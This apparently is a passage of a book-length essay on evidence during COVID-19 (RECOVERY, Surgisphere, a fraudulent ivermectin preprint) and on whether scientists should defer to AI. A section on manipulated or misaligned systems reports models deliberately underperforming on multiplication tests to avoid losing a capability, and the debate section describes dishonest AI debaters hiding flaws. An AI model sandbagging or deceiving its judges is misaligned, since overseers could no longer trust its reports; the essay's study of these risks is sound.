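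Open comment was a poor substitute for referees. Fraser and colleagues found that only 15.9% of COVID-19 preprints on the two servers received any comments there, while one study of antibodies in California received 582. However, readers forced the withdrawal of one preprint within three days; it had claimed an uncanny similarity between the coronavirus and HIV.

### RECOVERY

In early 2020 doctors had no proven drug for COVID-19, and many tried whatever seemed plausible. Researchers at Oxford set up the RECOVERY trial in nine days, according to *It is unprecedented*. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that the trial enrolled its first patients on 19 March and had 11,303 patients in 176 British hospitals by 8 June.

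The trial grew so quickly because it required very little work from busy staff. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces the design to a heart attack trial of the 1980s, whose organisers had made enrolment easy enough for ordinary hospitals to take part. In RECOVERY, a doctor confirmed that a hospital patient had proven or suspected COVID-19 and ruled out any unsuitable trial drugs. A computer then randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or usual care with one of the remaining drugs. Staff recorded only essential information, and the main outcome was whether the patient was alive 28 days later.

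Testing several drugs in one trial also reduced the number of patients needed. Five separate trials, each with 2,000 people on a drug and 2,000 on usual care, would need 20,000 people. A single trial in which all five drugs share one usual-care group of 2,000 would need 12,000.

On 16 June, 89 days after the first patients enrolled, the team announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. The University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020) reports that the team compared 2,104 patients who received it with 4,321 on usual care. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% died with dexamethasone and 41.4% without it, according to *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19*. Doctors would therefore prevent about one death for every eight ventilated patients they treated (1 ÷ 0.121). Patients who needed only oxygen benefited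 less. Those who needed neither did not benefit, and slightly more of them died with the drug (17.8% compared with 14.0%), though that difference could be chance. A small trial that mixed all three groups could easily have missed the benefit or led doctors to give the drug to everyone.

Patients and doctors knew who was getting which drug. This can bias judgements about how well someone is recovering, but it matters much less when the outcome is death. The researchers estimated that 4,000 to 5,000 lives could have been saved if doctors had known about dexamethasone from the start, according to BBC Science Focus' *Low-cost steroid dexamethasone a 'major breakthrough' in cutting COVID-19 deaths*.

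### Vaccine trials

Vaccine developers saved time mainly by not waiting between steps. They normally test a vaccine's safety in dozens of people, then its dose in hundreds, then its ability to prevent disease in tens of thousands, and they pause after each stage to study the results and find money for the next. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech combined the stages in one trial and started the largest stage on 27 July, while they were still following the first volunteers. Companies and governments also paid for manufacturing before they had results, which risked their money if a vaccine failed but did not expose the public to an untested vaccine.

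The final test was still as demanding as usual. About 43,000 volunteers received either the Pfizer vaccine or a placebo, at random and without knowing which. By November, 170 of them had caught COVID-19 after the full course, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. Since the groups were the same size, the vaccine had prevented about 95% of cases (1 − 8 ÷ 162).

Rare harms still took longer to find. The trial gave the vaccine to about 21,700 people, so by the rule of three it could have missed a harm that affected one person in 7,000. Regulators discovered the blood clots linked to AstraZeneca's vaccine only after millions of people had received it. The clots affected very roughly one person in 50,000 to 100,000.

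### Surgisphere

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study purportedly based on the records of 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals (Medical Xpress, 2020), which made it seem far larger than any trial. The study found a higher risk of death among patients who took the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. Within days, the World Health Organization (WHO) and several national regulators paused trials of the drug.

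The records supposedly came from Surgisphere, a small Chicago company whose owner, Sapan Desai, was one of the authors. The other authors had never examined the raw data. *The New England Journal of Medicine* had published another paper based on Surgisphere's data earlier that month, so the referees of two leading journals had accepted results that nobody outside the company could inspect.

Outsiders found the problem by comparing the papers with public figures. MORU, a tropical medicine research unit in Bangkok, had a strong motive to check because the *Lancet* paper had halted enrolment in the British part of its hydroxychloroquine trial. James Watson and his colleagues there helped to show that the *New England Journal* paper implied more hospital patients in Britain and Turkey than either country had. O'Mathúna (2022) reports in *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During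 COVID-19* that journalists asked Australian hospitals about Surgisphere and none had heard of it. *Thank you, James Watson. Thank you, Peter Ellis* (2020), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, credits Watson and Ellis with the retraction.

On 28 May more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for an independent check. Surgisphere told the auditors that client agreements prevented it from sharing the full dataset, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*. The other authors said they could no longer vouch for the data, and both journals retracted the papers on 4 June, 13 days after the *Lancet* paper was published.

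The retraction removed a claim that hydroxychloroquine was harmful, but doctors still did not know whether it worked. Medical Xpress reported that the drug's supporters stood to gain from the retraction. The RECOVERY trial settled the question for hospital patients the next day, when its investigators announced that the drug did not reduce deaths, according to *COVID-19 therapeutics*.

Britain's health service adopted dexamethasone on the day of RECOVERY's announcement, before the team had released a paper, so here too officials acted on data they had not inspected. But RECOVERY had a public protocol, an independent committee monitoring its data, and 176 hospitals that knew they had enrolled patients. Many people could have exposed the team if it had invented its results.

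### The ivermectin preprint

A flawed study of ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms, lasted much longer. On 13 November 2020 Ahmed Elgazzar and his colleagues in Egypt posted a preprint on the server Research Square describing a trial with 600 participants. They reported that the drug reduced deaths by about 90%. Readers viewed the preprint more than 150,000 times, according to EBGH's *Flawed ivermectin preprint highlights challenges of COVID drug studies* (2021).

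Jack Lawrence, a student in London, noticed that the authors seemed to have copied much of the introduction. He then obtained a data file that they had linked to since December. Grftr News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?* explains what he and several experts in detecting scientific fraud found:

- Some deaths in the file had happened before the trial's stated start date of 8 June 2020.
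- Four men aged 51, with nearly identical initials, had the same symptoms and blood results and died on the same day.
- Several patients' records contained the same misspelling of "cough".

Nick Brown, one of the experts, finished a first analysis within hours. He eventually found at least 79 records that appeared to be copies of others, according to Medical Brief. Elgazzar has defended the study. Research Square withdrew the preprint on 14 July 2021, eight months after the authors posted it. The data file had been linked for more than six of those months, so sharing the data did little good until someone suspicious examined it.

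By then the preprint had affected several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials. Suppose five honest trials of a useless drug together have 500 patients on the drug and 500 without it, and 50 die in each group. A sixth trial with invented data reports two deaths among 200 patients on the drug and 24 among 200 without it. The combined totals are 52 deaths in 700 with the drug and 74 in 700 without it, a statistically significant reduction of 30%. A reviewer who works only from the published totals can't see that the whole effect comes from copied patient records in one trial.

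In one published meta-analysis, the Egyptian preprint accounted for 15.5% of the effect on deaths. Another review, by Pierre Kory and colleagues, counted it as two trials. Andrew Hill and colleagues had published a third review eight days before the withdrawal and later said they would retract it, according to Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021). News of the withdrawal also spread slowly. Cruciani and colleagues admit in a *Correction* that they did not know about it when they submitted a review containing the trial in August 2021.

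Lawrence and his colleagues proposed in *Nature Medicine* that reviewers routinely examine each patient's data before combining COVID-19 drug trials, according to Medical Brief. Cochrane, an organisation known for careful meta-analyses, had already applied strict standards and judged the evidence too weak to tell whether ivermectin helped.

The *Lancet* paper was retracted sooner, probably because it had stopped the work of researchers who were able to check it. The ivermectin preprint mostly encouraged people who already wanted to use the drug.

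### Airborne transmission

Accepting a true claim too slowly can do as much harm as accepting a false one too quickly. On 28 March 2020 the WHO told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. It held that the virus spread mainly through droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two, so it recommended distance and hand washing. If the virus also spread in aerosols, particles small enough to float across a room, people needed ventilation and better masks too.

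Evidence for aerosol transmission appeared early. A preprint posted on 10 March reported that the virus stayed infectious in laboratory aerosols for hours. In May, American health officials described a choir rehearsal in Washington state after which 52 of 60 singers fell ill, apparently infected by one person. Scientists noticed this research. An April preprint on indoor transmission was the second most tweeted COVID-19 preprint that Fraser and colleagues found, with 21,831 tweets.

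In July 2020, 239 scientists supported an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne transmission. The WHO then said it could not rule out spread by aerosols in crowded indoor spaces. It did not clearly describe aerosols as a usual route of infection until 30 April 2021, almost 14 months after the first preprint.

The WHO's advisers had reasons for caution. Most infections seemed to happen at close range, and the virus spread less readily than measles, the standard example of an airborne disease. But aerosols are most concentrated near the person who exhales them, so close-range infection is consistent with both droplets and aerosols. The advisers mostly specialised in infection control, where droplets had been the default explanation for decades, and they demanded more direct proof of aerosols than anyone had produced for droplets. Physicists and engineers who studied how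 particles move through air had little influence on the advice. More papers would probably not have helped much, because the experts disagreed about what the existing ones showed and which side had to prove its case.

### Small studies and large ones

By May 2020, researchers had registered more than 1,000 COVID-19 studies, many small, redundant or poorly designed, according to *Competing with a pandemic*. *Randomized Trials Fit for the 21st Century*, a joint opinion of four heart associations, argues that such trials were often too small to answer the questions that mattered to patients, and that many apparent benefits disappeared in larger trials.

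Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 25% to 22%. A trial needs about 6,250 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If 31 teams split those patients into separate trials with 100 people in each group, each trial has only about a 7% chance of finding a significant benefit, so about two of the 31 would find one. In a trial that small, only a fall of about 12 percentage points or more is significant, so readers who saw only those two trials would think the drug reduces the death rate at least four times as much as it does.

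In principle, a reviewer could combine all 31 trials and learn about as much as from one large trial, but only if the teams give similar treatments, measure the same outcome and publish every result honestly. Researchers registered more than 60 randomised trials of ivermectin, and these often met none of those conditions. In TOGETHER, one of the larger trials, 14.7% of patients on ivermectin and 16.3% on placebo got worse and needed hospital care, not a significant difference, according to Medical Brief. A 2026 meta-analysis of 40 trials, *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, found no significant effect on deaths.

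Small studies were still useful. Doctors' early descriptions of patients in China helped others know what to expect, and one of them became the most cited COVID-19 preprint in Fraser and colleagues' data. Small steroid trials also helped confirm RECOVERY's result. In September 2020 a WHO group combined data from seven trials, including RECOVERY's data on ventilated patients, and again found fewer deaths with steroids. The group had agreed on its methods before it knew the results, so the small trials were coordinated even though separate teams ran them.

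For treatments with modest effects, a few large randomised trials achieved more than hundreds of small ones. But a large number of patients did not make a study reliable by itself, since Surgisphere claimed to have data on more patients than any of the trials enrolled. The large trials also needed data that other people could check.

### What carries over to AI

Some of the checks that exposed these failures would now be easy to automate. Before publication, an AI system could compare every paper's patient numbers with national statistics and search every data file for copied rows. It would probably have caught both Surgisphere and the ivermectin preprint. But AI could also help a dishonest author invent patients whose numbers match national statistics and whose records don't repeat the same misspellings. Editors would then need evidence from outside the file, such as confirmation from the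 hospitals that the patients existed.

Questioning authors will be harder when an AI system has done the analysis. Critics could ask Surgisphere's co-authors where the data came from, and those co-authors had reputations to protect, so they commissioned an audit and withdrew their names when it failed. A person who submits an AI system's analysis may be unable to answer such questions. STOC's committee had the same fear about authors who generate proofs with AI. But an AI system can keep a complete record of what it did, and a journal could refuse to consider any paper submitted without one. After Surgisphere, MORU similarly recommended that journals reject papers based on inaccessible data.

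Far more attention was also available for each claim about COVID-19 than for most scientific claims. Governments and thousands of researchers concentrated on one disease, yet most preprints about it attracted no comments on the servers. If AI increases output in every field at once, scientists can't all leave their own subjects to check work in other fields.

RECOVERY's design should work for other trials conducted under similar conditions. *Additional consensus recommendations for conducting complex innovative trials of oncology agents* attributes the success of the pandemic trials partly to four unusual advantages: a sudden supply of patients with no proven treatment, research staff reassigned from other work, mostly familiar drugs, and an outcome that took only 28 days to measure. Trials of AI-designed cancer drugs would usually lack all four. Even with a shared comparison group, testing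 1,000 candidate drugs on 2,000 patients each would require two million patients, so researchers would have to reject most candidates before testing them in patients.

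## Expert consensus and deference to AI

In early 2020 most of the WHO's advisers agreed that COVID-19 was not airborne, and people who trusted them often took the wrong precautions. Expert consensus is a good reason to believe something when specialists have reached it by assessing the evidence. But specialists can also agree because they trained in the same field or fear the same critics. As AI assesses more of the evidence, they may also agree because they all relied on the same model.

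### When agreement is evidence

The philosopher Boaz Miller argued in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that a consensus is a sign of knowledge only if knowledge explains the agreement better than anything else does. He gave three conditions:

- The specialists share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms. Otherwise they may only seem to agree.
- Several different kinds of evidence appear to support the conclusion. Otherwise everyone may be relying on one faulty method.
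- People with different backgrounds, interests and outlooks share the conclusion. Otherwise a common bias may explain it.

The WHO's advisers met the first condition but did poorly on the other two, because most of them came from one speciality and gave little weight to evidence from other fields.

AI can make a scientific consensus look stronger than it is. Suppose laboratories in 30 countries study a question with different instruments and reach the same conclusion. If they all use the same AI model to interpret their measurements, an error in that model could explain the agreement, however diverse the scientists are.

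The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed why independence matters. Suppose five judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right when at least three judges are. If they judge independently, the probability of this is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or about 94%. The table shows what happens if the judges follow an AI system instead.

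| How the five judges decide | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 94% |
| Each follows the same AI, right 80% of the time, on a random half of questions | 86% |
| All follow that AI on every question | 80% |
| All follow a better AI, right 95% of the time | 95% |

Experts who follow a good enough AI can be slightly more accurate as a group than if they judged independently, but their agreement adds no evidence beyond the AI's own answer. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, and five independent judges who are each right 80% of the time all say yes, then yes is 1,024 times as likely as no. It is only four times as likely if all five copied an AI that is right 80% of the time. An outsider who hears five experts agree can't tell whether they judged independently or copied the AI.

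Agreement is also weaker evidence if the experts checked only part of a result. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August. It found no confirmed substantive error remaining in a main result, but some assessments went much deeper than others, a difference that a tally of favourable reports would have hidden. For one result, other mathematicians had confirmed that a conjecture was false but had not reproduced the stronger theorem OpenAI claimed.

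### The Yang–Mills panel

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and says the company had asked outside experts to act as shepherds by organising groups to understand the results.

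The shepherds for Yang–Mills were Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, and they were unusually well qualified. Gross shared a Nobel Prize for explaining how the strong force behaves at short distances. Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote the official description of the Yang–Mills problem for the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven problems. In July, Douglas (2026) had shown in *Axioms for physical reasoning* how Lean could check some physics arguments that lack a rigorous proof if their physical assumptions were stated as axioms. He noted that constructing the full Yang–Mills theory would be a sizable part of solving the prize problem.

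The panel did not have to follow every step of the argument, because Lean could check the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. These checks proved necessary because the theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The panel wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

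The panel finished its report on this proof within a month of the announcement. For the first two weeks, other specialists could not examine the proof. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) describes pressure from mathematicians to publish the proof, and the panel's plan to release the Lean version first and the 1,147-page written proof later. The Lean files came out on 10 November with part of the material still missing, according to *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026).

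On 25 November Douglas and colleagues defended a short, fixed delay so that experts can release a result with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they thought the physics community should set such a policy, and they will not delay releases until it does. They published everything else OpenAI had sent them that day, marked as unassessed.

By Miller's conditions, the panel's acceptance is good evidence but not yet a broad consensus. Its members shared clear standards, and the Lean proof and their own tests were different kinds of evidence. But the five members were all senior theorists at American universities, OpenAI had approached them, and they issued joint statements, so Condorcet's calculation does not apply. They did show independence from the company by reporting that its theorem had been too weak and that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it built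 on.

Their verdict also leaves much of the physics open. The prize problem requires proof of a mass gap as well, meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and nobody had proved that by late November. According to Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), the existence proof is seen as giving a firmer basis to something physicists had already assumed.

### The cryptography panel

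On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in grids of points with hundreds of dimensions and is meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results, and Lean checked the proofs. Three papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time.

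A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that same month, so its members must have seen the results before the public did. They found that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main American standards for encryption and digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. They expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. The US standards agency, NIST, announced on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

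The panel could use Lean to verify that the algorithm works as stated, but not to determine whether it threatens the systems people use. Quasi-polynomial time means, roughly, that the number of steps grows like *n* raised to the power log *n*. For *n* = 1,024 that is 2¹⁰⁰, fewer than the 2¹⁰²⁴ of a simple exponential search but still far too many to carry out. These are not the attack's real figures, but they show why specialists have to examine the details of each system. Specialists also have to predict how quickly other people will improve the attack, and they can't check that prediction with a proof assistant.

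A case from July shows that expert consensus about security is provisional. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature system that had been open to expert attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of review. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours. The attack cut the expected work to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, though the larger versions remained impractical to attack.

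HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement. Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* points out that the designers had known about the attack since June and had weeks to check the mathematics. Cryptographers could also try the July attack on new keys for the smallest version of HAWK. They can't test the November algorithm this way because it needs a large quantum computer that nobody has built, so they depend more on the proof and the panel's reading of it.

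### Depending on other people's reasons

Most people who accept the panels' verdicts can't assess the reasons behind them. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that such trust is often rational, even for experts. He cited a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or judged every part of it. He concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or the community knows them rather than any individual. In a later article he added that relying on a colleague means relying on their character as well as their competence, since a careless or dishonest colleague can mislead you.

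AI makes experts dependent even in their own speciality. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a theorem about quantum games and left a stronger version open. When OpenAI's model proved the stronger version, Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the proof was correct, partly because there was supposedly a Lean formalization. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman in Proofs and Prompts, calls believing such results "basically an appeal to authority". Some experts still check results themselves. Quanta Magazine quotes Phillip Engel, who did all the computations he needed to convince himself of a different result, which Levent Alpöge had announced.

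Hardwig describes a chain of trust that ends with people who have the reasons for believing a claim. If the claim comes from an AI, the chain may end with a system whose character nobody can vouch for. People then have to trust either those who built and tested the system or a proof checker such as Lean, which works the same way whoever or whatever produced the proof.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman considers how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can't judge their arguments directly but can look for five kinds of indirect evidence. All five apply to AI, with some changes.

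| Evidence a novice can use | What it is worth for an AI system |
|---|---|
| How well each side argues | Little, since a language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer |
| Whether other experts agree | Little, if they used the same model or a similar one |
| Appraisals by qualified assessors | Potentially a lot, if outside evaluators have good access |
| Interests and biases | Points to the developer's commercial interests and to any aims the system acquired in training |
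| Track record | Potentially more than for a person, since testers can set it thousands of questions |

Goldman argued that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Correlated errors similarly make agreement between AI models weaker evidence.

He thought track records were the most promising evidence, because novices can sometimes check a prediction they could not have made. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. The factors of RSA-896 are a modern example.

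### Replacing one's own reasons

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that once a novice has identified a reliable authority, the authority's judgement should replace the novice's own reasons about the question, not just be added to them. If the authority is right more often than the novice, a novice who follows it only when its answer seems plausible will usually lose accuracy. For example, a patient who accepts a good doctor's diagnosis except when it feels wrong will usually do worse than one who always accepts it.

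Jennifer Lackey objects that people who put aside all their own reasons have no way to recognise an outrageous claim. She calls this the problem of the predatory expert, because a trusted authority could exploit such people. She would treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are strong evidence but must be weighed with other evidence. Zagzebski can reply that people should stop deferring once they have reason to doubt an authority. But the first reason for doubt is often what the authority says, and people can notice that only if they still consult their own judgement.

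Suppose an AI system is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and a specialist on 80%, and their errors are independent. Only the AI is right on 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of questions, and only the specialist on 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%, so the AI is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. The specialist should therefore accept the AI's answer when they disagree, as Zagzebski would advise. But her own opinion should still affect her confidence, because the AI's answer is about 99% likely to be right if she had reached the same answer herself and only about 83% if she had not.

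Lackey's view has a further advantage when there are several specialists. Suppose five of them judge each question before they see the AI's answer, and they overrule it whenever at least four of them disagree with it. They will correct about 3.7% of answers and wrongly overrule about 0.6%, which raises accuracy from 95% to 98%. If they had all replaced their own reasons with the AI's judgement, accuracy would have stayed at 95%. The real gain would be smaller, because some questions are hard for both people and machines.

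Philosophers have begun to apply these theories to AI. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald considers whether a system that may have no beliefs or intentions can be an authority, and notes that its users still have to recognise a reliable source and decide how to respond to it. Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argued in 2024 that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, though a person who uses a system well can form an expert partnership with it. Their view would give users little help in deciding whether to defer to a system that lacked understanding but was right more often than any human expert.

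In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Benjamin Lange accepts that some AI systems are authorities but rejects the idea that their outputs should replace people's own reasons. He argues that the usual objections to this are stronger for AI, because its reasoning is opaque and it can fail without the signs of doubt a person might show. He would count its outputs as part of the total evidence, which also gives people a reason to keep exercising their own judgement.

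### The argument for deference

The case for deferring to AI in science has three premises:

- On some class of questions, an AI system has a better track record than any human expert.
- Nobody has a better way to check its answers to those questions.
- People should believe the most reliable source available to them.

If all three are true, people should accept the system's answers to those questions, and experts who overrule it will usually be wrong.

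The first premise is now true of many well-defined problems. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test by the physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues, who collected 50 problems that theorists had solved but never published, each of which takes a leading specialist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90% of them. When the researchers gave it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, its output identified subtle errors in the human answers. It had actually solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of less than $3 each.

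But this case also shows that the second premise can fail. The system pointed to particular mistakes that the physicists could check, so they did not have to simply trust the system. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the wrong answers, now sends Astra one of his old papers every day to look for errors. In *Human skepticism and formal verification*, Friedman cites the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who views deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists belief until compelled. People can use a machine's abilities without simply deferring to it when a human sceptic can still follow its argument.

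Systems are also catching up in deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight problems from AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model. The system under test proposed experiments, a separate AI programmer ran them, and the system interpreted the results. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions and with the same AI programmer, at least two on each task, with a limit of 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor. The best human attempt at each task served as the baseline.

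A model's multiplier measures its skill relative to the best expert by comparing how much computing each needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 1.68, but its interval included 1, so it may have been no better than the experts. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, though their final scores have improved much more slowly.

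TasteVal gives some evidence that AI can match human judgement about experiments, but only where feedback is quick. Its tasks have clear scores and results within hours, and somebody else had already chosen the problem. A biologist who has to decide which of two five-year studies to fund gets no such feedback. The study's check for cheating also has a weakness, because it relied on an auditor built on Opus 5.5, and a model may miss the same violations that it commits. The auditor searched every run for rule-breaking, and people then reviewed the submissions it flagged. It flagged none of Opus 5.5's official submissions.

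Chess is probably the best case for deference to AI. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and engines have since moved far beyond human players. The best engine is rated roughly 800 Elo points above the best person, a gap at which the weaker player should score about 1% of the available points, though the human and engine rating lists are not strictly comparable. Grandmasters will usually accept that even a favourite move is bad if an engine rates it poorly. This is sensible because the rules are fixed, every game has a clear result, and engines have been tested on millions of positions.

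Many scientific questions are unlike chess. Four kinds of case cause trouble for the argument.

An AI's track record is evidence only about questions similar to those it has already answered. AI has been superhuman at Go since 2016, but in 2023 researchers found an odd strategy that beat KataGo, a leading program. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a Go program without help from a computer. The program had an excellent record, but almost none of its earlier games had resembled these.

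In science, people can build a system's track record only on questions whose answers they can check. If nobody can check its answers in one area, its record must come from other areas. Huxiu reports that a researcher used Astra to work out a new approach to quantum gravity, which neither an experiment nor a machine can currently test. Astra's success on Raju's problems is some reason to take the approach seriously, but it is weak evidence that the approach is correct. Scientists can partly solve this problem by recording a system's predictions about questions that nobody can answer yet but that experiments will eventually settle.

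An AI system's track record may be short even on questions that people can check. In the *QED* system, one model writes proofs and another verifies them. *QED* (2026) reports that the verifier accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and specialists later accepted all 17. That is an excellent start, but a verifier whose acceptances were wrong about 16% of the time would still have a 5% chance of being right on all 17.

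*Manipulated or misaligned systems.* A system can be very reliable on average but wrong on the questions where someone benefits from the error. Suppose a drug company's system answers 10,000 medical questions correctly except for ten about the company's own products. Its accuracy is 99.9%, better than any doctor's, and an audit of 300 random answers has only a 26% chance of including any of the ten. Such errors can occur without anyone planning them, because training can give a system aims that its developers did not intend. A system's behaviour in tests may also be misleading. In 2024 Apollo Research, an AI evaluation company, found that some models got many more multiplication problems wrong after reading that a high score would cause them to lose the ability to multiply.

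*Disagreement between AIs.* If two systems with equally good records give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, people can't use those records to decide which one to believe. A third system may break the tie, but if it resembles one of the others, its answer adds little evidence. People are then back in the position of Goldman's novice and must find some way to assess the arguments.

*Value judgements.* Whether a sleeping drug adds six minutes of sleep is a factual question, but whether six minutes are worth the side effects depends on what patients care about. How much evidence to demand before approving the drug is also partly a question of values, since it depends on how bad it would be to approve a useless drug or reject a good one. An AI system can't build a track record on such questions because there are no established answers to check it against. The Yang–Mills panel recognised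 a similar limit to its own authority when it left the policy on delaying releases to the wider community. An AI system can still help by working out the consequences of each choice.

### Debates before weaker judges

If people can't assess an AI's answer directly, they may be able to judge a debate about it. Two systems argue for opposite answers, each looks for flaws in the other's case, and a less capable judge decides. The hope is that a capable opponent makes a lie harder to defend than the truth.

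Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They gave the debaters a long story and the judges only a question about it with two possible answers, so the debaters knew far more than the judges. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without a debate and 88% of the time after one. AI judges improved from 48%, about chance, to 76%. When human judges instead heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 78% of the time.

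The checked quotations probably account for much of this success. A judge who sees a genuine sentence from the story has evidence, whoever supplied it. Debates about research often have no equivalent, because people disagree about what the data mean or whether a long argument is sound.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate again worked better than a single adviser assigned a random answer to defend. It also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. The results of that comparison were mixed on mathematics, programming and science questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. A specialist assessing a more capable AI is closer to this second situation.

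Dishonest debaters can also make an argument too long to check. In human trials of debate, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in 2020 that a debater could build a wrong argument from many plausible steps, and the opponent would know it was wrong but be unable to show where. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who examines ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. A proof assistant can check all 1,000, but only if the argument is written in a formal language.

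These experiments used models more than two years old. Newer debaters will be better at both finding and hiding flaws, so the results do not show whether today's judges would do better or worse. Debate may be most useful for finding the one calculation or measurement that would settle a dispute, so that people can check it themselves.

### Skills that specialists stop using

Judging a debate, reading a formal statement and overruling an AI all take skill, which specialists may lose if AI does their everyday work. In the earlier calculation, five specialists who were each right 80% of the time raised accuracy from 95% to 98% by overruling the AI when at least four of them disagreed with it. If each specialist is right only 65% of the time, the same rule lowers accuracy to about 92%. Even if these less accurate specialists overrule the AI only when all five disagree with it, accuracy is only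 about a tenth of a percentage point higher than the AI's alone. Specialists who have lost enough skill might as well defer to the AI, but then nobody would be left to notice its errors.

Medicine provides some early evidence. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. A few months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

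The opposite happened in chess and Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and found that players made markedly better decisions and more novel moves after superhuman programs appeared. Players can study with a program but must play tournaments without one, so they constantly practise playing unaided and soon learn whether they still can do it well. The doctors probably had much less reason to practise unaided.

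Many young scientists are in a position more like the doctors'. Theoretical physicists traditionally develop their intuition through years of calculation, and AI can now do much of that work. Kagan-Kans mentions a physicist who reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated in ten hours the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 handwritten pages. Huxiu reports that Raju has stopped taking new doctoral students for now. If other supervisors do the same, fewer people will be able to serve on a panel like the one for Yang–Mills in 20 years.

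Torres summarises a study of 226,000 American science and engineering dissertations, which found AI-generated writing in 29% of those filed in 2026. Graduates whose dissertations contained it were 17% less likely to go into academic research. Students who already planned to leave may have been more willing to use AI, so the finding does not show that AI harmed their training. Torres also mentions Stephen Turner's distinction between work, which is done for its result, and education, where doing the task builds the judgement that later research needs. A supervisor might sensibly let a senior colleague delegate a calculation to AI that a first-year student should do by hand.

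### What specialists may still do

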